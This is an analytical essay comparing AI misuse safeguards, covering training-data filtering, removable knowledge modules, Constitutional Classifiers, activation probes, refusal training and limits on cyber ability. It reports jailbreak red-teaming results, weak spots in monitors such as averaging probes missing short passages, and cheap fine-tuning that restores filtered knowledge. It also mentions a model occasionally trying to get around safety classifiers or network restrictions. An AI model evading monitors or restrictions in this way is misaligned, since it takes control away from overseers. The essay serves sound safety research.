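To check what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions on biology that relates to weapons but is harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The researchers observed no loss on general tests of common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge outside biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the filter's classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are truly hazardous. Apparently a model can miss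 a good deal of harmless text in training without doing worse on these general tests.

The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations when it processes harmful text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia-style text quickly disabled circuit breaking, but it had no effect on what the filtered models knew about biological threats.

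However, a filtered model can still use knowledge supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biological threats, and the filtered models did well on them when given the abstract of a scientific paper containing the answer. Combining filtering with circuit breaking helped, but an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text defeated every defence in the study.

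O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that hosts its model could make use of this weakness. It could filter the training data for everyone, then give trusted users a version with access to a database of dual-use knowledge. The database would be an external control, since the developer could grant or remove access for each customer. It is unclear how well this would work for demanding research. The researchers designed their questions to be easy for a non-expert who had the abstract, whereas designing a vaccine takes much more than looking up facts.

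The study's models were also weak by commercial standards. The researchers didn't train them to follow instructions and stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio. The study could not detect a loss of advanced scientific ability in models that had little to begin with, so the result doesn't refute the Frontier Model Forum's warning about severe damage to science and medicine. It does show that a filter aimed at one subject needn't make a model worse at everything else.

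### What filtering takes from neighbouring subjects

It is harder to determine how removing dangerous knowledge affects legitimate work on closely related subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. Because useful documents often contain dangerous passages, they filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. In one version, the model reads the flagged tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaces them.

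The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They measured the effect of filtering by calculating how much computing power an ordinary training run would need to reach the same level in medicine. For the largest model with token filtering, this was about 1/7,000 of the power actually used. Document filtering had a much weaker effect, at about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities.

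A more sensitive measure, how well the models predict biology papers, does show a trade-off. Rathi and Radford varied the filter to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For any given loss in medicine, token filtering did less damage to the neighbouring subject of biology than document filtering did, but it still did some. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one, which answers the worry that a model has to understand a subject before it can learn to refuse questions about it.

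Filtering had similar effects in protein language models, which learn to predict missing amino acids in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns to predict words. Biologists use them to estimate what a mutation will do. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained such models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights and withheld viral proteins from some of them. Every filtered model was worse at predicting viral sequences, but the change on other proteins was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

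Maiwald and colleagues measured how closely each model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. At 3 billion weights, filtering lowered the average score for viral proteins by 0.124. Most of the loss came from the retrovirus family, and scores for influenza-type viruses hardly changed. The filter therefore removed little ability for some of the viruses that might concern a biosecurity expert. The researchers ran each training configuration only once, which makes differences between model sizes less certain.

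The damage to viral predictions grew with model size, and Rathi and Radford found the same with medicine. If this continues in much larger models, filtering will remove more of the targeted knowledge, though nobody has published a comparable test on a commercial model. The same trend also makes filtering worse for legitimate users of that knowledge. A developer with many customers in virology would lose more by filtering a large model than a small one, even if the model's scores in law or history stayed the same.

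Maiwald and colleagues are less optimistic about durability. Further training on the withheld sequences restored almost all of the lost ability, and for the largest model this cost $47 to $79 in rented computing power. They estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, so 10,000 steps of resistance is large only compared with the very low resistance of earlier methods. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar concession and put more hope in the scarcity of suitable text, since producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. Scarcity is a low barrier for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are already public.

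Easy reversal is a serious problem for anyone who publishes weights, but it matters much less to a company that keeps its weights private and controls what customers can fine-tune. For such a company, the measured loss from filtering is mostly knowledge of the filtered subject and some related subjects. That loss is smaller than the capability-protection explanation suggests for nerve agents and larger for cybersecurity, where attackers and paying customers want much the same knowledge.

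### Knowledge in removable weights

Filtering also applies to everyone who uses the model. A company that wanted one version for the public and another for a vetted biosecurity laboratory would have to train two models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes this as prohibitively expensive for frontier models. Gradient routing avoids the need for a second model by storing dangerous knowledge in a small, designated part of the weights that the developer can delete or switch off after training.

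The method comes from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024). After each batch of text, training software computes a gradient, which is used to adjust every weight so that the model would have predicted the text better. Normally the software applies the whole adjustment, but with gradient routing it applies only the part that falls on weights chosen for that kind of text. Researchers choose those weights by judgement and trial, much as they design the network itself, and the weights need enough capacity for the subject.

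Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking, which treats training text in three ways:

- When a classifier is confident that a text is dangerous, the model uses all its weights to read it, but only the designated weights learn from it.
- When the classifier is confident that a text is harmless, the software temporarily sets the designated weights to zero, so that the rest of the model learns to do without them.
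- When the classifier is unsure, all the weights take part and all of them learn.

After training, the developer permanently sets the designated weights to zero, and most of the dangerous knowledge disappears with them.

Gradient masking is preferable to filtering when it is unclear which documents are dangerous. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole model learns from it. With gradient masking, the designated weights already specialise in the subject, so they absorb most of what the model learns from an unlabelled document. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. As they left more of the Spanish text unlabelled, filtering soon failed to keep the language out, while gradient masking deteriorated more slowly. But the model trained with gradient masking was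 somewhat worse at English than the filtered one.

In a more realistic test, the researchers removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, gradient masking removed more of this knowledge than filtering out either biology articles alone or articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. Masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%, a small safety tax. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, about as many as for the filtered models, compared with only 13 million for a model that had undergone unlearning after training.

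Roland and colleagues applied the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, gives a model removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stands in for specialised code. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run produces a model with 16 possible configurations. To produce just five of these by filtering, the researchers needed five training runs and five times the computing power. They tested models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and at every size GRAM came close to filtering in both what it kept and what it removed.

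The researchers scored each method by the fraction of an ordinary training run that would give the same ability, so a score of 1 means no loss. In a trial on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on general material and filtering scored 0.96. On the realistic subjects, the researchers then hid the labels of half the training data. GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85, so the filtered model still had most of the ability it was supposed to lack.

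Roland and colleagues could also turn a module partly on. As they increased its contribution from zero to one, the capability returned to its normal level and general performance did not change. A developer could therefore adjust a module much as it would a classifier's threshold. If developers who avoided data filtering later adopt removable modules, the permanence of filtering probably deterred them more than the location of the safeguard did.

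GRAM has no known commercial use yet. Anthropic, which collaborated on the method, reports that it has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues warn that building it into a commercial system would take significant effort and add complexity developers may prefer to avoid. They do not know whether the modules would stay separate through post-training. Some dangerous capabilities may also overlap so much with general knowledge that no method can separate them. The GRAM paper dates only from July 2026, so the lack of commercial use is weak evidence about what developers want.

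## Experiments on what external classifiers cost

An external classifier leaves the model's abilities intact, but it uses extra computing power, blocks some harmless requests and needs upkeep. Anthropic has published detailed figures for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, its summary of the second generation, puts the added computation at about 1%, down from 23.7% for the first. It also reports a steep fall in refusals, but part of that fall comes from a change in what Anthropic measured.

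### From written rules to a threshold

Anthropic bases its classifiers on written rules that it calls a constitution. A version of Claude without refusal training generates example requests and answers from these rules. Anthropic then translates and paraphrases the examples, or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise a subject in many wordings. It also adds ordinary requests from contractors to reduce false positives.

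This material is used to train two language models, an input classifier and an output classifier. After every token of the answer, the output classifier gives a new score that estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. It has to detect harm early because the company can't take back words the user has already read.

For its 2025 tests, Anthropic tried many pairs of thresholds, one for each classifier, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. The classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

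### The 2025 results

In a test with cash prizes, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make an early prototype with much stricter settings answer ten forbidden questions. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that worked on all ten. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would make it useless as a product. One submission seemed to succeed, but Anthropic traced it to a mistake in the surrounding software, which kept releasing up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The classifier itself had worked, so the engineers knew which part to fix. This slightly supports the attribution explanation.

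Anthropic then added more harmless categories to the rules, recalibrated the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. It reports that 86% of synthetic jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% against the same model with the new classifiers. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. A version with broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

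Anthropic also opened a model guarded by the classifiers to the public for a week. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but by the end of the week one team had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week, so the demonstration couldn't test how quickly it can repair them, and the tunability explanation relies on quick repair.

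### What moving a threshold does

Raising a classifier's threshold blocks fewer harmless requests but misses more harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones. The classifier's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless requests and on 4 for harmful ones. The last two columns of the table show the total damage, measured in blocked harmless requests, for a developer that considers a missed harmful request 100 times as bad as a blocked harmless one and for a developer that considers it 1,000 times as bad.

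| Threshold (invented example) | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Damage if a miss counts 100 | Damage if a miss counts 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 22,750 | 23 | 25,050 | 45,750 |
| 2.5 | 6,210 | 67 | 12,910 | 73,210 |
| 3.0 | 1,350 | 159 | 17,250 | 160,350 |

Of these three thresholds, 2.5 is best for the first developer and 2.0 for the second, although they have the same classifier. If either developer trains a better classifier that raises the average score of harmful requests to 5, a threshold of 3.0 blocks 1,350 harmless requests and misses only 23 harmful ones, which is a better result for either developer than any row of the table.

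Google DeepMind made a similar calculation for its Gemini probes. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates:

loss = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each e is the error rate on one set of test prompts. The weight w is 50 for blocking ordinary requests, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for blocking harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The network engineer's question about malware is in the last group, so blocking people like her counts one twenty-fifth as much as blocking ordinary users. The probe that the team selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of the security questions, and it missed 8.6% of short, plainly worded attack requests. Although a threshold is easy to change, no setting would have worked well for her in cybersecurity.

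### Reusing the model's own computation

Much of the 2025 system's computation came from running a second language model over every conversation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether Anthropic could instead reuse the main model's computations. They compared probes with separate classifiers that took about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation to run as the main model. They also tried retraining a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier while leaving the original in place.

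The retrained layer performed about as well as the classifier that cost 25%. The best probes fell between the 2% and 9% classifiers and added almost no computation, but their design mattered a great deal. A probe that averages its scores over a whole text did worse than the smallest classifier, because a short harmful passage disappears in a long average. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a moving average, which updates after each token:

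mₜ = 0.5·sₜ + 0.5·mₜ₋₁

sₜ is the score of the current token, and m starts at zero. The final score is the highest value of m. In a text of 1,000 tokens where two neighbouring tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, the plain average is 0.002, but the moving average peaks at 0.75. If only one token scored 1, the peak would be 0.5.

The Google DeepMind team had the same problem with very long prompts. Its simple averaging probe missed 99% of the harmful requests in them, while the selected probe, which scores short windows of text and keeps the highest score, missed 3%. Training on long prompts also solved the problem but was 22 times as expensive. The team got its best results by passing uncertain cases from a probe to a language model. This combination cost about one-fiftieth as much as the language model alone and made slightly fewer weighted errors, though the margins of error overlap.

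Cunningham and colleagues also explain why they did not train the main model to do the classifying or to resist jailbreaks by itself. They expected side effects on its performance, less freedom to patch it later, and more complexity in an already complicated training process. These are the capability and tunability explanations as given by people who build the safeguards, but the study did not measure any of the three effects. Its cost figures for the probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because the true ones would reveal confidential details of the model. Of the harmful test prompts, about 4,000 were disguised versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions, and about 2,500 came from people attacking other classifiers. Nobody attacked the probes directly, so the results may overstate how well they work.

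### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that further testing found two kinds of jailbreak that could get past the first design because it judged requests and answers separately. These jailbreaks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74% of a set of doctoral-level science questions without a jailbreak, but 49% under one jailbreak and 32% under another.

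In the first of three design changes, the researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the answer together with the request that led to it. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

Next came a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and passes on only suspicious exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues give the cost of such a system as

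cost = c₁ + f·c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the expensive one. In Anthropic's cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If c₂ is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and more than three-quarters of it is the first stage.

The final step therefore replaced the first stage with a probe. The probe reads activations from every layer of the model and costs almost nothing, and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives roughly 0.055, an eighth of the cascade's cost. For those exchanges, the system combines both opinions:

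final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with an external classifier helps because their errors overlap less than those of two external classifiers do. On stored jailbreaks, the probe and a small classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

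Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each version. It counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
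| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe with external classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold reduction in computation in Anthropic's abstract compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which used the most computation of the four designs. Compared with the first design, the reduction is about 29-fold. The cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, partly because it had two stages and partly because its second-stage classifier was newer and more efficient, which alone gave a threefold reduction. The 1% figure is instead the extra computation the final system would add to Claude Opus 4's traffic.

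Anthropic's summary describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is correct against the 0.38 points reported in 2025. But Anthropic's rebuilt version of the first design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and against that the drop is about a third. The two older figures come from different systems and were measured differently. The 0.38 points is an increase over an unguarded model in 5,000 sampled conversations, under rules about chemical weapons. The 0.073% is the rebuilt version's refusal rate in its first week of production, with broader rules and a different model. Anthropic had also set the rebuilt version's thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, whereas the 2025 limits allowed far more refusals. The thresholds probably explain much of the difference, so a developer could have achieved much of the reduction without inventing anything new, though the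 system would have missed more jailbreaks.

The final system also refuses slightly more often than the exchange classifier or the cascade. The probe saved computing power but did not reduce false positives.

The security gains are less certain than the savings. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one is encouraging but could be luck. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and rewards between rounds. Experts working outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing.

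### When the underlying model changes

Duan (2026) points out in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that an external classifier that reads only text is easier to reuse than a probe, because a probe is tied to one model's activations. Duan trained probes on two small open-weight models, then changed the models without updating the probes. Compressing the weights to make a model cheaper to run rarely did much harm, but fine-tuning caused a large drop in accuracy in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

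Accuracy here means how often a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a harmless one. A probe can stay equally accurate by this measure and still block more harmless requests. If an update added 0.5 to every score in the invented example above, harmful requests would outrank harmless ones as often as before, but a threshold of 3.0 would block 6,210 harmless requests instead of 1,350.

Shire and Kim (2026) found this in public models in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated one. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although ranking accuracy barely changed in any of the 18. Eight of those ten increases came from the first of two batches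 of tests. The batches differed in both the type of update and the format of the prompts, so the results don't give a typical failure rate.

Other evidence is more favourable to reuse. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) applied probes from four base models to successors trained for chat or for reasoning, and the probes' ranking accuracy hardly changed. But the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. They were partly detecting alarming language, so using them to block prompts could stop a security engineer from asking legitimate questions.

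Repairing a probe takes little work if the developer knows that it needs repair. Duan matched the new model's activations to the old ones, without new labelled examples. In one set of tests, this recovered at least half of the lost ranking accuracy or brought it back above 0.70 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) in all 111 damaged cases. Shire and Kim found that this kind of repair often left the false-positive rate off target. Running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and setting the threshold again did work, and it takes far less work than retraining a language model. A developer that checked only the ranking would have missed almost all of the damage. Probes therefore stay easy to tune, but the developer has the added work of checking them at every model update.

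### The missing comparison

Anthropic wrote the rules, chose the forbidden questions, set the rewards and graded the answers with language models. Outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, also attacked versions of the system, but the 2026 paper thanks them without reporting their results separately. Anthropic has a commercial interest in reporting few refusals and low costs, though it did publish the vulnerabilities testers found.

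The choice of topic also helps keep refusal rates low, because few people ask a chatbot about anything close to chemical or nuclear weapons. The rate can therefore be low across all traffic but high for a particular profession. If chemists and biologists sent 1% of requests and received all the refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of their requests were refused. Low refusal rates are harder to achieve in cybersecurity, which the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 also have to cover.

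Above all, the experiments don't compare the classifiers with an equally serious effort to change the weights. The closest comparison is a test on a sample of prompts from the 2025 prize programme. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to 14%. The figure was 2% with an input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. But the safety training was general, while Anthropic had built the classifiers for exactly these subjects. The participants had also reworded many of the questions until they looked harmless. Anthropic's researchers did try fine-tuning a model on successful attacks, and found that what it learned about text did not reliably carry over to code. They describe those experiments as preliminary and give no figures.

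A fair comparison would give refusal training or data filtering the same synthetic examples and computing budget as the classifiers, then test both systems against the same attackers. It would measure how much ability the model loses through training or filtering, how many harmless requests the classifiers block, and how much they add to running costs. Anthropic has not published such a comparison, so its results show that a strong external safeguard can have small drawbacks, but not that an equally strong safeguard in the weights would have larger ones.

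## What developers say about where their safeguards sit

Developers' documents only partly support the claim that safety measures that bring only costs tend to sit outside the weights. Companies routinely train their models to refuse harmful requests, which puts a safeguard that brings mostly costs in the weights. For the most dangerous subjects, they add classifiers, monitoring and account controls, and they seldom report removing knowledge from a model. In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit its models' cyber ability through training, but it has not published a controlled measurement of the effect.

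### The Frontier Model Forum's statement

The Frontier Model Forum makes the most direct statement about industry practice. In *Frontier Mitigations*, dated June 30, 2025, it writes that developers "currently rely more heavily on post-deployment mitigations", which they can implement and assess more reliably.

The sentence ends a passage on distillation and unlearning, so it compares external measures with attempts to remove capabilities from a model. The Forum covers refusal training in a separate chapter, where it treats it as common practice. The sentence is therefore good evidence that developers preferred external measures to capability removal, but not that they preferred them to refusal training.

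The Forum also describes problems with capability removal. A developer that relied on distillation would have to pay to build and maintain several specialised models to serve all its customers. After unlearning, a model may infer the missing knowledge from related facts it still has, even if nobody restores that knowledge by fine-tuning. Similarly, even if a developer filtered every document about a harmful synthesis out of the training data, the model might still help with it by combining general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques.

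Reliable implementation and assessment comes closest to easier attribution, though it does not quite match any of the four explanations. A developer can test a classifier separately and count its mistakes, whereas the Forum says the field lacks reliable ways to assess alignment training. The Forum also notes that developers can adjust the thresholds of probes and classifiers to suit their tolerance for risk, which supports tunability. It warns that heavy data filtering would make models less useful, which supports capability protection. The Forum does not rank these reasons.

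The Forum also doesn't say how many developers use each measure. It mainly describes its members' practices, including methods they were still researching. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were members at the time, but xAI, which makes the Grok models, was not. The report came out before the experiments on removable knowledge modules, so it can't show whether those experiments have changed anyone's mind.

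### Measures the companies disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, covers most kinds of safeguard. The table combines it with Anthropic's later documents and the measures that OpenAI, Google and Meta have described.

| Developer | Measure | Where it sits | Stated purpose or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Filtering of training data | Weights | Data cleaning, with no safety purpose given |
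| Anthropic | Post-training on the company's written values | Weights | An assistant that behaves according to those values |
| Anthropic | Probe and classifier against cyber misuse | Outside | Blocking attacks while allowing defensive work |
| Anthropic | Verification of security and biology users | Outside | Legitimate work that the classifiers would block |
| Anthropic | Monitoring of the company's own use | Outside | Catching misaligned behaviour |
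| OpenAI | Deliberative alignment and safe completions | Weights | Following a written policy, and answering safely where possible |
| OpenAI | Two-tier classifier for biology | Outside | Preventing biological misuse |
| OpenAI | Warnings and loss of access | Outside | Stopping repeated high-risk requests |
| OpenAI | Rate limits | Outside | Preventing abuse and sharing access fairly |
| Google | Probes against cyber misuse | Outside | Weakness of current training methods, and low cost |
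| Google | ShieldGemma classifiers | Outside | Detecting specific types of harm |
| Meta | Llama Guard and LlamaFirewall | Outside | Adjustable categories of harm, and layered detection |

Google has released ShieldGemma, and Meta has released Llama Guard and LlamaFirewall, for other developers to use. These releases show that both companies invest in external safeguards, but not which safeguards protect their own chatbots.

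Anthropic's measures against chemical and biological weapons are more informative because the company links them directly to a risk threshold. It treats Opus 5 as possibly able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons of this kind. Anthropic lists the protections it considers appropriate for this level of risk: real-time classifiers, controls on who is exempt from them, rewards for reporting weaknesses, threat intelligence, rapid responses to jailbreaks and security against theft of the weights. None of these changes what the model learns. Anthropic also trains Opus 5 to refuse harmful requests, but does not list that training among these protections.

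Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of its models. An appendix to its *Risk Report* (2026) covers reviews of past activity, isolated computing environments, code reviews and classifiers that block actions. For Opus 5, Anthropic says this monitoring caught the model occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. The model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. External safeguards are therefore also useful when the model misbehaves without an attacker involved.

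Rate limits play little part in any of these accounts. The Frontier Model Forum mentions them once, as a restriction on an AI agent's access to other systems. OpenAI's limits on customers serve partly to manage capacity and share access fairly. Anthropic's list for chemical and biological risks includes no rate limit.

That is understandable, because a rate limit applies equally to harmful and harmless requests. Someone who needs only a few dangerous answers would never reach it. It could still slow an attacker who is searching for a jailbreak. When outside testers tried to break Anthropic's newest classifiers, they found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At a limit of 1,000 attempts a day, making that many from a single account would take more than six months, although an attacker could open several accounts. Rate limits are therefore weak evidence for the claim, even though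 a developer can change them very easily.

### Refusal training in current products

Refusal training is the most important counter-example. Developers use it for almost all types of harmful requests, and they have kept working on it since external classifiers became available.

Anthropic tested Opus 5 on subjects including child safety, self-harm, eating disorders, election integrity and influence operations. In one test, it asked both the finished model and a version without safeguards to run a covert influence campaign. The finished model refused, while the other version tried but was far from able to run a campaign by itself. Anthropic also found that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt than with no system prompt. On these subjects, the system prompt, which is outside the weights, strengthens behaviour that the model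 has already learned.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to follow a written safety policy. OpenAI gives a model a request and the relevant part of the policy, and the model reasons about the policy before it answers. A second model, which can also read the policy, selects the good examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, the second model scores new answers against the policy, and OpenAI uses these scores to train the model further.

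Anyone at OpenAI could edit the policy's text in minutes, but the edit changes the model's behaviour only after more training. When Anthropic changes its classifiers' rules, it retrains only a smaller model used solely for classification, while OpenAI has to retrain the model its customers use and check that the model's other abilities haven't suffered.

With GPT-5, OpenAI also introduced safe completions. Older refusal training taught a model to judge the request and either comply or refuse. Safe-completion training scores the answer instead, penalising unsafe content according to its severity and otherwise rewarding helpfulness, which can include offering a safer alternative. The network engineer who asks how malware spreads might get an explanation of the main routes and warning signs, but no working attack code.

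A classifier that only blocks or allows answers could stop the attack code, but it couldn't write the useful explanation that should replace it. Even if a fallback model writes the answer, the amount of detail still depends on that model. Safe completions therefore give developers a reason to put a safeguard in the weights, and they make refusal training less of a pure drawback for people with legitimate but sensitive questions.

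Refusal training can also change from one model to the next in ways that are hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 came out two months after Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards that customers encounter. Of the models tested, it helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic does not say whether it accepted weaker refusals because its classifiers would catch the malicious requests, or whether the change was a side effect of making the model more helpful.

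### Limiting cyber ability through training

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. In 2026 Anthropic also tried to limit what its models could do in cybersecurity.

The first case is Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had recently announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber abilities that it released only to selected organisations. Bathgate's *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* reports that Anthropic said it had tried to lower Opus 4.7's cyber ability in particular. "Differentially" implies that Anthropic meant to leave other abilities intact. But the company did not say what it had done, and "experimented" leaves open whether the attempt succeeded.

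Opus 4.7 also had external safeguards that detected and blocked high-risk cyber requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), published on April 16, the day of the release, quotes Anthropic as saying it expected lessons from the safeguards' real use to help it release models as capable as Mythos more widely. Reducing Opus 4.7's own cyber ability could not serve that purpose as directly. Anthropic could reuse the safeguards' rules and training examples with a stronger model, but customers who wanted Mythos for its cyber skills would not want those skills reduced.

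Anthropic described a milder approach for its next models. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8. The system card says the same and attributes any cyber skill to general improvement. Anthropic also describes the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 as having no targeted cyber training.

Even with cyber tasks left out of its training, Opus 5 could still learn about security from websites and ordinary programming. Anthropic mentions filtering and classifying its training data, but doesn't mention removing material on attacks. Leaving out the tasks is therefore a weak safeguard, though it still counts as in-weight because it changes what the model learns.

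Its effect is hard to determine from the published scores. Anthropic switched off the safeguards and compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on tests of hacking ability. In the Firefox test, the models had to turn known crashes in an old version of the browser into working attacks. In OSS-Fuzz, they had to find and exploit a flaw in open-source software. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and CyScenarioBench simulates multi-step attacks.

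| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: working attacks in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete attacks | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench: complete attacks in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

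Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at turning them into attacks. A safeguard with that effect would be useful, because defenders need to find flaws more often than they need to exploit them. However, the two models differ in more than their cyber training, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of leaving out that training. To measure it, Anthropic would have to train two copies of Opus 5 that differed only in the cyber tasks. It could then also check whether leaving out those tasks made the model worse at ordinary programming.

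Anthropic avoided cyber training for both this model and Opus 4.8, yet complete attacks on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. Leaving out that training may have had some effect, but it did not keep cyber ability low as the models improved in general.

Outside testing found even less evidence of a lasting gap. The UK's AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, poorly defended ones. Opus 5 completed one full simulated attack in 8 of 10 attempts. The simulations had no active defenders and gave the model a starting point, so the results are weak evidence about well-protected companies. But they suggest that a model can be worse at writing exploits and still be nearly as dangerous on networks with outdated software and reused passwords.

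In addition to the omission, Anthropic screens Opus 5's traffic for cyber misuse with a probe and a classifier, modelled on its Constitutional Classifiers. These safeguards block attack development and tests that break into live systems, but they allow customers to search source code for flaws, which the original safeguards on Claude Fable 5 did not. Anthropic expected the Opus 5 safeguards to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Anthropic says it later allowed the same kind of search on Fable 5.1. It had changed its mind about which requests were too dangerous, and it could apply the new rule to more than one model.

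Leaving out cyber training may also make the external safeguards more effective. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a cyber request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 had no cyber training and produced only two complete attacks on ExploitBench, so a harmful request that reaches it is less likely to get a working attack. Anthropic doesn't give this as its reason for choosing Opus 4.8, but the arrangement depends on that model being weaker than Fable 5.2.

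### Outside as well as inside

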